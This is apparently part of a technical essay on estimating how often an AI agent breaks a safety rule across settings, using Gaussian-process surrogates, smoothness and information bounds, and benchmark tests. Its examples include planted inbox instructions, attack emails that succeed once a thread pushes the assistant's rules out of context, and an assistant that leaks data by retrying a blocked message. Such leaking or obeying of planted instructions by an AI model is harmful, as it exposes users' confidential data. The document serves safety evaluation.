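The density p_θ(r) is a product of three factors: the probability that k transitions occur, the probability of their types, and the density of their times. Each factor varies smoothly with θ. But runs can have any number of transitions, and the derivatives of the density might be very large for runs with many transitions, so the proof must also show that the integral of the derivatives converges. It converges because the derivatives grow only polynomially with k, while the Poisson probability of k transitions shrinks faster than any polynomial grows. The same argument applies to every higher derivative.

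The Poisson step needs some care when the population has no upper limit. A population that grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size can go through infinitely many transitions in a finite time, and the published proof covers such cases only briefly. An epidemic among a fixed number of people doesn't have this problem.

### What the approximation theorem leaves open

The second result in the same paper is that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any ε > 0, some sample from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel lies within ε of that function. A violation rate that varies smoothly with the setting is continuous, so the prior doesn't exclude it.

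That is much weaker than it may sound. The theorem measures distance by the L2 norm, the square root of the average squared error, so a large error in a narrow region may add little to the distance. Suppose the violation rate is 5% everywhere except in a band covering 1% of the range, where it is 60%. A flat line at 5% then has an L2 error of only √(0.01 × 0.55²) = 0.055, although it misses the only dangerous settings.

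More importantly, even when a suitable function exists under the prior, 80 runs, or even 8,000, may not be enough to find it. In a 2018 tutorial, Bortolussi and colleagues explain that the approximation holds in the limit of infinitely many observations, even for discontinuous functions. With a finite number of runs, they expect a poor fit wherever the function jumps or has no limit on its slope. The earlier paper advises users to keep sampling until the predicted uncertainty is small enough, but this only works if the length scale is about right. In one of that paper's epidemic models, which satisfies the smoothness theorem, the fit still missed a region where the true function was very steep.

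### A shorter proof for agents

An AI agent isn't a population of molecules or patients. Its state is a growing text, so "polynomial in the state" has no clear meaning. Fortunately, most agents don't need the theorem. If an agent has a limit on its steps and on the length of each output, and its tools also return outputs of limited length, only finitely many runs are possible. The violation rate is then a finite sum:

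v(x) = Σ_{r ∈ A} Π_i p(step i | everything before it, x)

Sums and products of smooth functions are smooth, so if each step's probability depends smoothly on x, the violation rate does too, even for an agent that remembers its whole conversation. For some factors, the dependence is exactly linear. If x is the probability that an inbox contains a planted instruction, then v(x) = (1 − x)·v(0) + x·v(1).

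Without the limit on steps, the violation rate can jump. Suppose an assistant keeps retrying a blocked message, and each attempt leaks data with probability x. If it can retry forever, the probability that it eventually leaks is 1 for every x above zero, but 0 at x = 0. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) explains that in discrete-time Markov chains, the probability of reaching a bad state is continuous in the parameters if the chain has no loops, but can jump if it has them. These jumps occur where a transition becomes possible or impossible. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) explains that software tools commonly consider only parameter values that leave the set of possible transitions unchanged, because this permits stronger continuity assumptions.

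With a limit of 100 attempts, the leak rate is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, a polynomial and therefore smooth. It rises from 0% at x = 0 to 10% at x = 0.001 and 63% at x = 0.01. An evaluator who tested only at x = 0 and x = 0.05 would learn very little about the shape in between, even though the function is smooth.

### Sampled and deterministic outputs

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns the scores z into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. At any positive temperature, these probabilities are smooth functions of the scores. Jones (2026) points out in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that the scores of ordinary "dense" transformers are smooth functions of the network's numerical input. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, the output can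 jump when the choice of sub-network changes. Samplers that discard all but the most probable tokens also cause jumps.

At temperature zero the model always picks the top-scoring token, and smoothness fails. Suppose the model chooses between sending a message and not sending it, and the score for sending minus the score for not sending equals x. At temperature T, the probability of sending is then 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), and its slope at x = 0, where the scores are equal, is 1/(4T). This slope is 0.25 at T = 1, 2.5 at T = 0.1 and 25 at T = 0.01. At T = 0.01, the slope is practically zero half a unit away from x = 0.

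Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, proved a general form of this for small changes in a model's weights. As the temperature falls to zero, sensitivity vanishes if one token has the top score, and for almost every direction of change it grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for it. The same algebra applies when a factor of the setting moves the scores. Ties are also easy to find. On most of the commercial endpoints they tested, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find inputs that each gave more than one first token at the lowest temperature. They studied single tokens from random inputs rather than an agent's decisions, but an agent produces thousands of tokens per run, so there are many chances for a near-tie.

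A deterministic agent can still have a violation rate that varies gradually if something else in the run is random. Suppose each run draws one attack email from a collection of 200, and each email succeeds once the thread exceeds a critical length specific to that email. The violation rate at length x is then the share of emails whose critical length is below x. This rate rises in steps of half a percentage point, and it rises slowly if the critical lengths are well spread out. It rises abruptly if they are all close to the length at which the assistant can no longer see its instructions.

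Temperature can be a factor in the setting. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, measured how fast the distribution of a model's text changes as a quantity such as temperature varies. For one prompt to a model with 70 million parameters, the distribution changed fastest near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5. It varies smoothly with temperature throughout that range, so even a continuous factor can have narrow regions where behaviour changes quickly.

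### Settings that enter as text

Most factors reach the model as text, which comes in whole units, so a thread can have 20 or 21 messages but not 20.5. Requiring the violation rate to vary smoothly with such a factor doesn't rule out any set of rates, because an infinitely differentiable curve can pass through any list of rates at 10, 11, 12 messages and so on. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, argue that transformers learn to represent sentences as continuous functions over a continuous input space. If so, we can meaningfully ask how a model would respond between two inputs, but its responses to the two inputs themselves can still differ by any amount.

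A Lipschitz constant would help, because it caps how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. But worst-case constants for transformers either don't exist or are too large to be useful. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, has no such constant unless something limits its inputs. When every layer has a constant, the standard bound for the whole network is the product of the layers' constants, and *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) obtains its bound this way. If each of 32 layers could at most double a difference, the product would be about four billion.

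Observed behaviour is far milder than that on average, but people disagree about how mild. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) defends a Lipschitz assumption on the ground that small edits and paraphrases change next-token probabilities only modestly. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews many studies in which the format of a prompt, the order of its examples or an irrelevant sentence changed the model's predictions although the task stayed the same. Both can be right, because an edit can leave nearly every token's probability unchanged but alter the probability of the token that decides the outcome. Modest changes can also add up over a long run.

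Numbers written in a prompt are a particularly clear example of where behavior can change abruptly. Arnold and colleagues asked models whether a given integer was larger than 42. The distribution of answers changed sharply at 42 for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama, but did not change noticeably anywhere for the base models. The jump was a sign of competence, since the correct answer changes there. Similarly, a banking agent that must report transactions above $10,000 should behave differently at $9,999 and $10,001, and the better it follows the rule, the worse a smooth surrogate will fit across that threshold. An evaluator can often predict where such jumps are by reading the instructions.

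Others are harder to foresee. When Arnold and colleagues gave the models only an integer as input, the Pythia models' output changed abruptly between the inputs 2020 and 2021. This is probably because their tokenizer, which splits text into units called tokens, encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two.

### Thresholds and rules that change

The software around the model adds its own thresholds. A mail tool may reject messages with more than 50 recipients, and the software may drop the oldest messages once a thread exceeds the context window. If the oldest message contains the rule about confidential data, the violation rate can jump at that length. Modelers can treat the two sides of a known threshold as two categories and fit a separate smooth function to each. Permissions and tools are already categorical, so slopes don't apply to them.

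The proof also fails if the property changes with the setting, because the set A then changes too. Suppose each customer chooses how many outside emails the assistant may send per run. If the assistant sends exactly four in 30% of runs, raising the limit from three to four lowers the violation rate by 30 percentage points, even though the assistant behaves the same way. In general, the change in the rate is at most the change for a fixed rule plus the probability that a run violates the old rule or the new one, but not both. An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording the number of emails in each run and applying every customer's limit to the same records afterwards.

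### How steep the function can be

Differentiability is thus easy to satisfy for an agent that samples its outputs, but it isn't enough to show that the violation rate in 20-message threads is close to the rate in 10-message ones. For that, we need to know how steep the violation function can get. Two bounds give a partial answer. We derive them from standard facts about probability, not from experiments on agents.

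For a graded factor x, define the score of a run as s(r) = d ln p_x(r)/dx, the relative change in the run's probability per unit of x. Differentiating v(x) = Σ_{r ∈ A} p_x(r) gives

v′(x) = Σ_{r ∈ A} p_x(r) s(r) = Cov(1_A, s)

where 1_A is 1 for a violating run and 0 otherwise. The sum equals the covariance because the average score is zero, which follows from the probabilities always summing to 1. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of 1_A is v(1 − v), and the variance of the score is the Fisher information I, so

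|v′(x)| ≤ √(v(1 − v) · I)

This inequality is familiar in the study of chemical reactions. Arampatzis, Katsoulakis and Pantazis (2014) derived it from the Cramér-Rao theorem in *Accelerated Sensitivity Analysis in High-Dimensional Stochastic Reaction Networks*, and *Parallel replica dynamics method for bistable stochastic reaction networks* (2017) gives a short covariance argument for it.

The Fisher information of a whole run is manageable because it is a sum over steps. *Pathwise Sensitivity Analysis in Transient Regimes* (Arampatzis, Katsoulakis and Pantazis, 2015) shows this for Markov chains whose transition probabilities are all positive. An agent with memory fits this description if its "state" is the entire record so far.

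Suppose a run has 100 steps and each contributes 0.04 to I, so that I = 4. A step contributes that much if the agent is equally likely to take either of two actions and raising x by one unit would shift the probability of one of them from 50% to about 60%. At a violation rate of 5%, the slope is then at most √(0.05 × 0.95 × 4) = 0.44 per unit of x. If one unit is 20 messages, as in the earlier scaling of thread length, the violation rate changes by at most 2.2 percentage points per message.

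The slope bound applies at a single point, and the rate can rise faster as it gets higher. To bound the change over a distance, we can substitute v = sin²φ. The bound then becomes |φ′| ≤ √I / 2, so φ can change by at most 1 per unit when I = 4 throughout. Starting from 5%, the rate could reach 7.4% after one more message, 44% after ten and 89% after twenty.

If each step contributes a fixed amount, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the length of the run doubles the permitted slope. That growth is mild compared with what can happen without sampling. Jones fed small and large language models an average of their own next-token embeddings, which makes each step a smooth, deterministic function of the last, and found chaos at some settings. In the smallest model, changing how the computer grouped requests into batches altered the text of 173 of the 192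 chaotic loops. Ordinary agents differ from these loops because they choose tokens at random, but the experiment illustrates that the smoothness of one step guarantees little about many steps.

Arampatzis and colleagues use the inequality to discard parameters whose small bounds show that they have little effect. They stress that a large bound doesn't imply a steep function. In a model of protein maintenance, this screening let them set aside more than 85% of 4,160 sensitivities before running any computationally demanding simulations. An evaluator with many factors might screen them the same way.

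The bound is loose for agents mainly because it counts every change in behaviour, including a greeting that becomes more formal in longer threads. Recording only whether each step leaks excludes the irrelevant changes. If every step has the same small chance of a leak and the log of that chance rises by g per unit of x, the information in the reduced record is about g²v. With g = 1 and v = 5%, the bound falls from 0.44 to 0.05, almost exactly the true slope. But the evaluator then needs to know g, and estimating it is as hard as the original problem.

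### Comparing any two settings

Categorical factors need a bound without derivatives. Pinsker's inequality provides one. For any two settings x and x′,

|v(x) − v(x′)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions over whole runs. It too is a sum over steps: the average divergence at each step, given the same record so far. An even choice that shifts from 50% to 51% has a divergence of 0.0002. Over 100 such steps the total is 0.02, and the violation rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Over 10,000 steps the total is 2, the bound is 100 points, and it excludes nothing.

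The bound can be tightened when violations are rare. Recording only whether each run contains a violation can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two violation rates is at most the divergence between the two distributions of runs. If the rate in the first setting is 5%, the rate in the second can be at most 10.6% after 100 steps, compared with 15% under the earlier bound. After 10,000 steps, it can still be as high as 90%.

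The total divergence is the same whether a "step" is a token or a whole tool call, because the divergence of a tool call is the sum over its tokens. A run of 10,000 tokens is not unusual for an agent, so the bound will be useful only for settings that hardly affect the model. Removing a tool makes some runs impossible, so the divergence becomes infinite in one direction. It may remain finite in the other, and Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction.

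An evaluator can estimate the divergence without observing any violations. She takes runs recorded in one setting, has the model compute the probability of the same tokens under the other setting's prompt, and averages the difference in log-probability. If the tools also respond differently in the two settings, the calculation has to include the probabilities of their responses too. Every token contributes information, whereas counting violations yields one yes or no per run. But the method needs log-probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public endpoints return them.

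Even with good estimates, these bounds would rarely determine a length scale. In the 100-step example, a slope of 0.44 at a 5% violation rate corresponds to a log-odds slope of 0.44 / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 9 per unit. Under a squared exponential kernel with s = 1, the slope of the latent function has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, which is 1 for ℓ = 1 and 4 for ℓ = 0.25. The bound therefore allows functions steeper than is typical under either prior, so an evaluator can't use it to choose between the two length scales for the 20-message threads.

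## Tests on stochastic models whose violation rates are known

Since theory doesn't determine the length scale, an evaluator needs to measure the errors of a Gaussian process fitted to a limited number of runs. This is hard for an AI agent, whose true violation function is unknown, but easy for a small stochastic model, because researchers either have a formula for the true rate or can run the simulator thousands of times at every parameter value. They can also measure the surrogate's calibration, meaning how well its stated uncertainty matches its actual error. They usually report satisfaction probabilities, 1 − v, which have errors of the same size as those in v.

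### A Poisson process with an exact answer

The simplest test, by Bortolussi and colleagues in 2014, uses a Poisson process, a stream of random events that arrive at a constant average rate λ. The property is that fewer than four events occur in one unit of time, so the violation rate is

v(λ) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

which rises from 0.2% at λ = 0.5 to 73% at λ = 5. They simulated the process at 46 values of λ, with 1, 5 or 10 runs at each value, and generated 20 data sets for each number of runs. They set the length scale in advance (ℓ = 0.71 in the convention used here), so the test doesn't cover the errors that come from fitting it badly.

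| Runs per value | Root-mean-square error | True values outside the 95% interval | Runs per value for the same error without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 11% | 11 |
| 5 | 8 points | 6.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 6 points | 4.8% | 34 |

The last column compares the two methods at equal accuracy. By that measure the surrogate reduced the number of runs 11-fold with one run per value, 4-fold with five and 3.4-fold with ten. The saving shrinks because the prior supplies much of the accuracy when data are scarce, and matters less as runs accumulate. It also varied a lot by luck: with one run per value, the worst data set was worth 4 separate runs per value and the best was worth 87. (The exact formula for v implies slightly larger averages than the published ones, about 14, 25 and 43 runs.)

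Bortolussi and colleagues consider the estimate extremely accurate with as few as five runs per value, but that depends on the purpose. An error of 8 percentage points is small enough to see the shape of the curve, but too large to tell whether an agent's violation rate is below 1%.

The intervals were too narrow with one run per value and about right with ten. But these percentages are averages over the whole range of λ, so they can look right even if the intervals fail badly in one part of it.

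### Steep regions in the epidemic model

The second model in the 2014 paper is an epidemic whose parameters are an infection rate and a recovery rate. The property is that the epidemic dies out between times 100 and 120. When Bortolussi and colleagues varied only one rate, 2,000 runs spread over 200 values gave a curve close to separate estimates that used 5,000 runs each.

They then varied the infection and recovery rates together, with 10 runs per point. Over ten batches of data, the surrogate differed from the 5,000-run estimates by 3.7% on average, and 4.7% of those estimates fell outside its 95% intervals. The procedure took 1.5 seconds per batch, while the 5,000-run estimates on a 16 × 16 grid took about 13 minutes.

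The surrogate did worst at high infection rates, where the satisfaction probability changes steeply as the recovery rate rises. It underestimated the probability there, although the overall share of misses was almost exactly the intended 5%. This happened because the kernel builds in the assumption that the function varies equally fast everywhere. A length scale short enough for the steep region would waste runs on the rest of the surface.

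Underestimating satisfaction means overestimating violations, which is the safer mistake, but the error went in that direction by luck. Smoothing lowers peaks and fills in valleys, so it would underestimate a narrow peak in the violation rate.

### Gene expression and the cost of simulation

A third model describes how the bacterium *E. coli* produces the protein LacZ. One property that Bortolussi and colleagues checked requires the amount of protein to stay within 10% of its expected value for some stretch of 5,000 seconds. Another describes a burst of production followed by a long pause. The researchers varied the rates at which two molecules detach from their binding sites, first separately and then together.

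When one rate varied at a time, the surrogate took 18 to 95 seconds and separate estimation took 165 to 920 seconds. When both rates varied, the surrogate took 177 seconds for steady production and 100 for bursts, while separate estimation took 1,600 and 772. The surrogate was eight to ten times faster mostly because it used 10 runs per point and separate estimation used 100. Bortolussi and colleagues judged the agreement largely from the shapes of the two surfaces, so we can't conclude from the timings that the results were equally accurate.

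### Savings at equal accuracy

The same problem affects the epidemic timings much more. The drop from 13 minutes to 1.5 seconds is a 520-fold speed-up, but it compares a rough estimate with a far more precise one. The extended journal version, Bortolussi (2016), has data for a fairer comparison on the epidemic, the gene-expression bursts and a model of a virus multiplying in a cell, where the property is that the infection starts late and then grows quickly. Each test varied two parameters and measured the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, over a grid of 256 pairs of values.

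| Model | Separate estimates, 100 runs at 256 values | Surrogate, 10 runs at 100 values | Surrogate, 10 runs at 256 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2.7 points, 1.2 s | 3.5 points, 8.9 s | 2.4 points, 37 s |
| Viral infection | 3.5 points, 1,204 s | 4.5 points, 65 s | 2.0 points, 190 s |
| Gene-expression bursts | 4.3 points, 1,100 s | 4.1 points, 40 s | 3.2 points, 142 s |

When the surrogate had data at all 256 values, it was more accurate with 10 runs per value than separate estimation was with 100. It therefore needed at most a tenth as many runs, consistent with the one tenth that Bortolussi and colleagues give in their 2018 tutorial. The surrogate can need even fewer runs when some values are skipped. For the gene-expression bursts, a total of 1,000 runs at 100 values gave about the same error as 25,600 runs at all 256.

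For the viral model, the published comparison overstates the surrogate's speed advantage. The reported 19-fold speed-up treats the surrogate's error of 4.5 points as similar to the 3.5 points from separate estimation. With 50 runs per value, separate estimation had an error of 4.7 points and would have taken about 600 seconds, so the speed-up at roughly equal accuracy is closer to ninefold.

As in the Poisson test, the surrogate's advantage over separate estimation shrinks when runs are plentiful. With 200 runs at each of the 256 values in the epidemic model, the surrogate's error was 1.0 point, compared with 2.0 for separate estimation. Separate estimation needs four times as many runs to halve its error, so the surrogate needed about a quarter as many runs for the same error.

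Whether fewer runs save time depends on the simulator. In the epidemic model, the surrogate was 30 times slower than separate estimation at similar accuracy, because simulating took almost no time and fitting the kernel took 34 seconds. Another comparison on the same model gave a 520-fold speed-up. Bortolussi and colleagues described the method as "several orders of magnitude faster" than separate estimation in the 2014 abstract, but changed this to "considerably faster" in the published article. For language-model agents, whose runs can take minutes and cost dollars, the number of runs is the better measure, and the evidence supports a reduction of roughly three- to twentyfold at equal accuracy.

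Bortolussi's results also show how an evaluator should divide a fixed budget of runs. In the viral model, about 5,000 runs gave an error of 1.7 points whether 100 values had 50 runs each or 256 values had 20 each. The same two splits gave errors of 2.7 and 2.5 points in the gene-expression model. However, using too few values can increase the error. In the epidemic model, 12,800 runs gave an error of 2.0 points when spread over 64 values and 1.3 points when spread over 256.

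Repeating runs at a few settings may also make the stated uncertainty misleading. With 64 values in the epidemic model, going from 5 to 200 runs per value narrowed the average 95% interval by a factor of 4.1, from 15.2 to 3.7 points, but reduced the error by a factor of only 3.0, from 6.1 to 2.0 points. More runs at the same settings provide little information about the function between them, and the narrower intervals apparently didn't fully account for this.

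### Sparse fits and adaptive sampling

A surrogate could lose accuracy if the software uses inducing points, a small set of locations that stand in for the full data, and could gain accuracy if the evaluator uses earlier runs to choose later ones. Piho and Hillston tested both ideas on the same epidemic property, again varying two rates. Every method used 225 parameter values with 10 runs each. The sparse methods used 49 inducing points, and the adaptive ones placed 144 of the 225 values on a regular grid before choosing the other 81. The reference was a 20 × 20 grid with 3,000 runs per point.

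| Method | Mean error | Largest error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 4.4 points | 16.6 points | 17.0 s |
| Sparse, regular grid | 4.2 points | 14.7 points | 4.5 s |
| Sparse, later runs where uncertainty is highest | 3.3 points | 13.1 points | 6.2 s |
| Sparse, later runs where the fitted surface is steepest | 3.0 points | 14.0 points | 3.9 s |
| Sparse, later runs at random | 4.9 points | 14.9 points | 3.5 s |

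Adaptive sampling reduced the mean error of the sparse surrogate by 21% to 29%, but hardly reduced the largest error. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous settings should care more about the largest error, which was at least 13 points for every method.

The sparse fit was also slightly more accurate than the standard one, even though it makes an additional approximation. Piho and Hillston suggest that the two programs tuned the kernel differently. The fitted amplitude was about 2.7 in the standard version and 4.5 in the sparse ones.

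An earlier version of their experiment supports the suspicion that kernel tuning matters a great deal. In that version, Piho and Hillston held the kernel parameters constant and used 400 parameter values instead of 225. Both adaptive methods had a mean error of 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the sparse fit on a grid and 4.2 for the standard surrogate. Adaptive sampling still improved the sparse method, but no longer made it more accurate than the standard surrogate. Other details also changed between the versions, including the number of inducing points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. A gain of about one percentage point on a single model is also weak evidence for a particular sampling rule.

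Both versions measure accuracy only at points where the satisfaction probability is above 2%, to leave out the flat parts of the surface. That makes sense for an epidemic, but for an agent, violation rates below 2% may be the ones that matter. A mean error of 3 points at higher rates is little evidence of whether a surrogate can distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

### A polynomial with a different guarantee

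The reliability of a Gaussian process's intervals depends on its prior. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate that has no prior. They draw parameter values at random, compute the satisfaction probability at each one, and fit a polynomial by linear programming, which also gives an error margin λ (unrelated to the Poisson rate above). With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is within λ of the true function for all but a fraction ε of the parameter values, weighted by how often the sampling distribution produces them.

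By a standard bound for this kind of program, (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + d) sampled values are enough, where d is the number of unknowns. A quadratic in two parameters has six coefficients, so d = 7 including the margin, and 400 values are enough for ε = η = 0.05. With six parameters, d = 29 and 1,280 values are enough, far fewer than the 15,625 on a grid with five levels per parameter. A quadratic may fit badly, in which case the guarantee still holds but λ is large.

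The guarantee also does not limit the error in the remaining 5% of parameter values, so a dangerous region that covers 1% of the values could lie entirely within that 5%. If the sampling distribution matches deployment, the guarantee covers 95% of use, which is useful for estimating an average but not for finding rare, risky settings. The probabilities at the sampled values also have errors of their own if they are estimated from a limited number of runs. Chi and colleagues extend the method to that case by combining it with statistical model checking.

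Their models are also less smooth than the epidemic and gene-expression models. They include Markov decision processes, in which some choices have no fixed probability and the analysis assumes the best possible policy. In one example, a cloud service can respond to a fault by repairing it locally or moving the request to another machine. The best choice can change with the parameters, so the function consists of separate pieces, one for each optimal policy, and a single polynomial has to approximate all of them. The evaluation covers 2,997 benchmarks but concentrates on finding the best parameter values. On the benchmarks that both search methods solved, their results mostly agreed to within λ, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of error over the whole function.

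### Smooth functions of one or two parameters

The epidemic, viral and gene-expression models all meet the conditions of the smoothness theorem by construction. Tests on them can reveal errors caused by steep slopes or too little data, but not errors caused by a jump in the violation rate, which might occur when an agent's oldest instructions drop out of its context window. The simulators also give error-free records, so a monitor's mistakes don't affect the results.

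The small number of parameters may be an even bigger limitation, since each Gaussian-process test varied only one or two. On a 16 × 16 grid over two parameters, every untested point has close neighbours, but that quickly stops being true as factors are added. Suppose ℓ is a quarter of each factor's range, and an evaluator knows the latent function exactly at three evenly spaced values of a single factor. Under the squared exponential kernel, this removes about 65% of the prior variance halfway between two neighbouring values. On a full grid with six factors, the shares multiply, so exact knowledge at all 3⁶ = 729 settings removes only 0.65⁶, or about 8%, of the prior variance at the point halfway between neighbours on every factor.

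A surrogate can do much better with six factors if most of them have little effect or if their effects are nearly additive on the log-odds scale. Whether either condition holds depends on the particular agent, so it can't be checked with an epidemic model that has two rates.

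## Choosing the next runs and computing a deployment-wide rate

With six factors, an evaluator can test only a small share of the settings, so she has to choose them well. She can choose them one at a time by fitting the surrogate to the runs so far, picking the next setting, running the agent there, and refitting. An *acquisition rule* is the formula that uses the current surrogate to score each candidate setting. The right formula depends on whether she wants to estimate the whole violation function, the set of settings where the violation rate is above a limit, or the average rate in deployment.

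### Learning the whole function

Let v̄(x) be the posterior mean of the violation rate in setting x, and let C(x, x′) be the posterior covariance between the rates in x and x′. The simplest rule picks the setting with the largest posterior variance:

x_next = argmax C(x, x)

Piho and Hillston used this rule in their epidemic experiments, choosing settings in batches. Because the settings with the highest variance tend to be close neighbours, they grouped random candidates into clusters and chose only among the cluster centres to avoid near-duplicates.

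The largest-variance rule ignores what a run would reveal about other settings. The integrated-variance rule includes this. By the law of total variance, one more run at x lowers the variance of the rate at x′ by an average of C(x, x′)² / (v̄(x)(1 − v̄(x))), so the rule is

x_next = argmax Σ_{x′} C(x, x′)² / (v̄(x)(1 − v̄(x)))

In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) apply the same criterion to simulators whose output is a number with normal noise. The reduction then doesn't depend on the outcome of the run, and they compute it exactly from integrals of the kernel. With yes-or-no outcomes, the formula gives only the average reduction.

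Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, score a setting by

h(v̄(x)) − E[h(v(x))]

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome and E is the average over the posterior. If thousands of runs have established that a setting's rate is 50%, both terms equal one bit and the gain is zero. The next outcome there is unpredictable, but it would teach the evaluator nothing. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 100%, the second term is zero and a single run yields a full bit. Houlsby and colleagues can also aim the rule at the kernel's parameters. That is attractive when few settings have been tested, since the length scale is then the main unknown.

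The rules can disagree even in a very small problem. The table shows the rules applied to the email assistant after 40 runs on 10-message threads and 40 on 30-message threads, with ℓ = 1 and the same approximations as before.

| | 10 messages | 20 messages | 30 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean rate | 10.4% | 15.8% | 22.8% |
| Standard deviation of f | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 4.8 points | 5.3 points | 5.7 points |
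| Information gain from one run | 0.017 bits | 0.015 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Average cut in the summed variance of the three rates | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The largest-variance rule selects 10 messages when applied to the latent function and 30 when applied to the rate. Information gain also selects 10, and integrated variance selects 20. For a safety report, the variance of the rate is usually the relevant one, because the latent function can be very uncertain in settings where every plausible rate is tiny.

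### A new setting or another run in an old one

In this example, 20 messages is a new setting and the other two are old. A run in the new setting cuts the total variance by 1.3%, and a repeat at 10 messages cuts it by 1.2%, so the choice hardly matters. Binois and colleagues explain this by proving that repeating an old setting is the best next step whenever the noise in a single run exceeds a certain threshold at every candidate setting. Yes-or-no runs are very noisy. On the log-odds scale, one run has an error variance of about 1/(v(1 − v)), which is 11 at a violation rate of 10% and 101 at a rate of 1%, compared with a prior variance of 1.

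The answer changes if the length scale is shorter. With ℓ = 0.25, a run at 20 messages would cut the total variance by about 9%, and a repeat at either end by less than 0.5%. An evaluator who isn't sure of the length scale should therefore lean towards new settings, which also provide the evidence she needs to estimate it. In Bortolussi's tests, spreading a fixed number of runs over more parameter values did as well as or better than using fewer values, which also supports trying new settings.

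Repeats have practical advantages, though. Building a new test environment for an agent can take an engineer hours, while a repeat requires only another run. Repeats also give a direct estimate of the rate in one setting, which the evaluator can use to check the surrogate. Binois and colleagues use an algorithm that plans several steps ahead, so it can include the value of later repeats in a new setting. A similar calculation could include the time needed to build each environment.

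### Finding the settings above a limit

Suppose the company wants to know where the assistant's violation rate exceeds 20%. If γ is the latent value that corresponds to the limit (−1.39 for 20% under the logistic link), the probability that setting x is above the limit is

P(v(x) > c) = Φ((μ(x) − γ) / τ(x))

where μ and τ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of f. In the thread example, this gives 4% at 10 messages, 20% at 20 and 66% at 30.

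The classic rule for this problem, the *straddle*, picks the setting with the highest value of 1.96 τ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|. This value is larger when the prediction for a setting is uncertain and close to the limit. The values for the three thread lengths are 0.13, 0.44 and 0.51, so the next run would use a 30-message thread.

*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules on yes-or-no outcomes, repeating each experiment 280 times. With two factors, every rule designed to find a limit beat a quasi-random baseline, which spreads the runs evenly, and the straddle was among the best. With eight factors, the straddle did worse than the baseline. Rules that consider only the information a run provides about its own setting also failed, because they kept returning to the edges of the space, where the posterior is most uncertain.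 On a six-factor problem, one such rule placed 99% of its runs near an edge, compared with 47% for the baseline.

Two rules for choosing the next run performed well throughout. Both score a run by its expected effect on the classification of all settings. Letham and colleagues showed how to compute this effect exactly under the probit link. One rule picks the run expected to leave the least entropy about which settings are above the limit, and the other picks the run expected to most change the estimated size of that set. Choosing a run generally took less than a second.

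The benchmarks came from research on human perception, where the limit was a 75% chance of a correct answer. Safety limits are usually much lower, so an evaluator would see fewer informative outcomes per run. The baseline of evenly spread runs did well, which is probably the most useful result for agents with many factors. Any adaptive rule should have to beat that baseline before anyone relies on it.

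### The average rate by Bayesian quadrature

The average rate in deployment is A = Σ w(x)v(x). *Bayesian quadrature* treats such a weighted sum or integral as an unknown quantity and derives its distribution from the Gaussian process. Its posterior mean and variance are

E[A] = Σ_x w(x) v̄(x)

Var[A] = Σ_x Σ_{x′} w(x) w(x′) C(x, x′)

In the textbook version, the Gaussian process describes the integrand directly, and both quantities have closed forms. If zᵢ = Σ_x w(x) k(x, xᵢ) is the average covariance between the deployment settings and tested setting i, then

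E[A] = m + **z**ᵀ (K + E)⁻¹ (**y** − m)

Var[A] = Σ_x Σ_{x′} w(x) w(x′) k(x, x′) − **z**ᵀ (K + E)⁻¹ **z**

These closed forms don't apply to a violation rate, because the link function is nonlinear. The evaluator can instead draw a few thousand complete functions from the posterior, pass each through the link, and compute the weighted average of the result. The mean and variance of those averages estimate E[A] and Var[A].

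Suppose 50% of the assistant's threads have 10 messages, 30% have 20 and 20% have 30. The estimated average rate is then 14.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Treating the errors at the three lengths as independent would give 3.1 points, which is too small: if the surrogate overestimates the rate at 10 messages, it probably overestimates it at 20 as well. (The estimate of 10.4% at 10 messages is well above the observed 5%, since both the prior and the runs on long threads pull it up.)

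Quadrature also supplies its own acquisition rule:

x_next = argmax [Σ_{x′} w(x′) C(x, x′)]² / (v̄(x)(1 − v̄(x)))

One more run at 10 or 20 messages would cut the variance of the average by 1.9%, and one at 30 messages by only 0.6%, because few threads are that long.

However, 80 runs drawn at random from the deployment distribution would have estimated a rate of 14.5% with a standard error of 3.9 points, without needing a kernel. Quadrature isn't automatically more precise than plain sampling. It is most useful when the runs already exist, or when w is likely to change, since the evaluator can recompute the average without more testing. It can also save runs when outcomes in different settings are strongly related, which is how ProEval uses it on language-model benchmarks.

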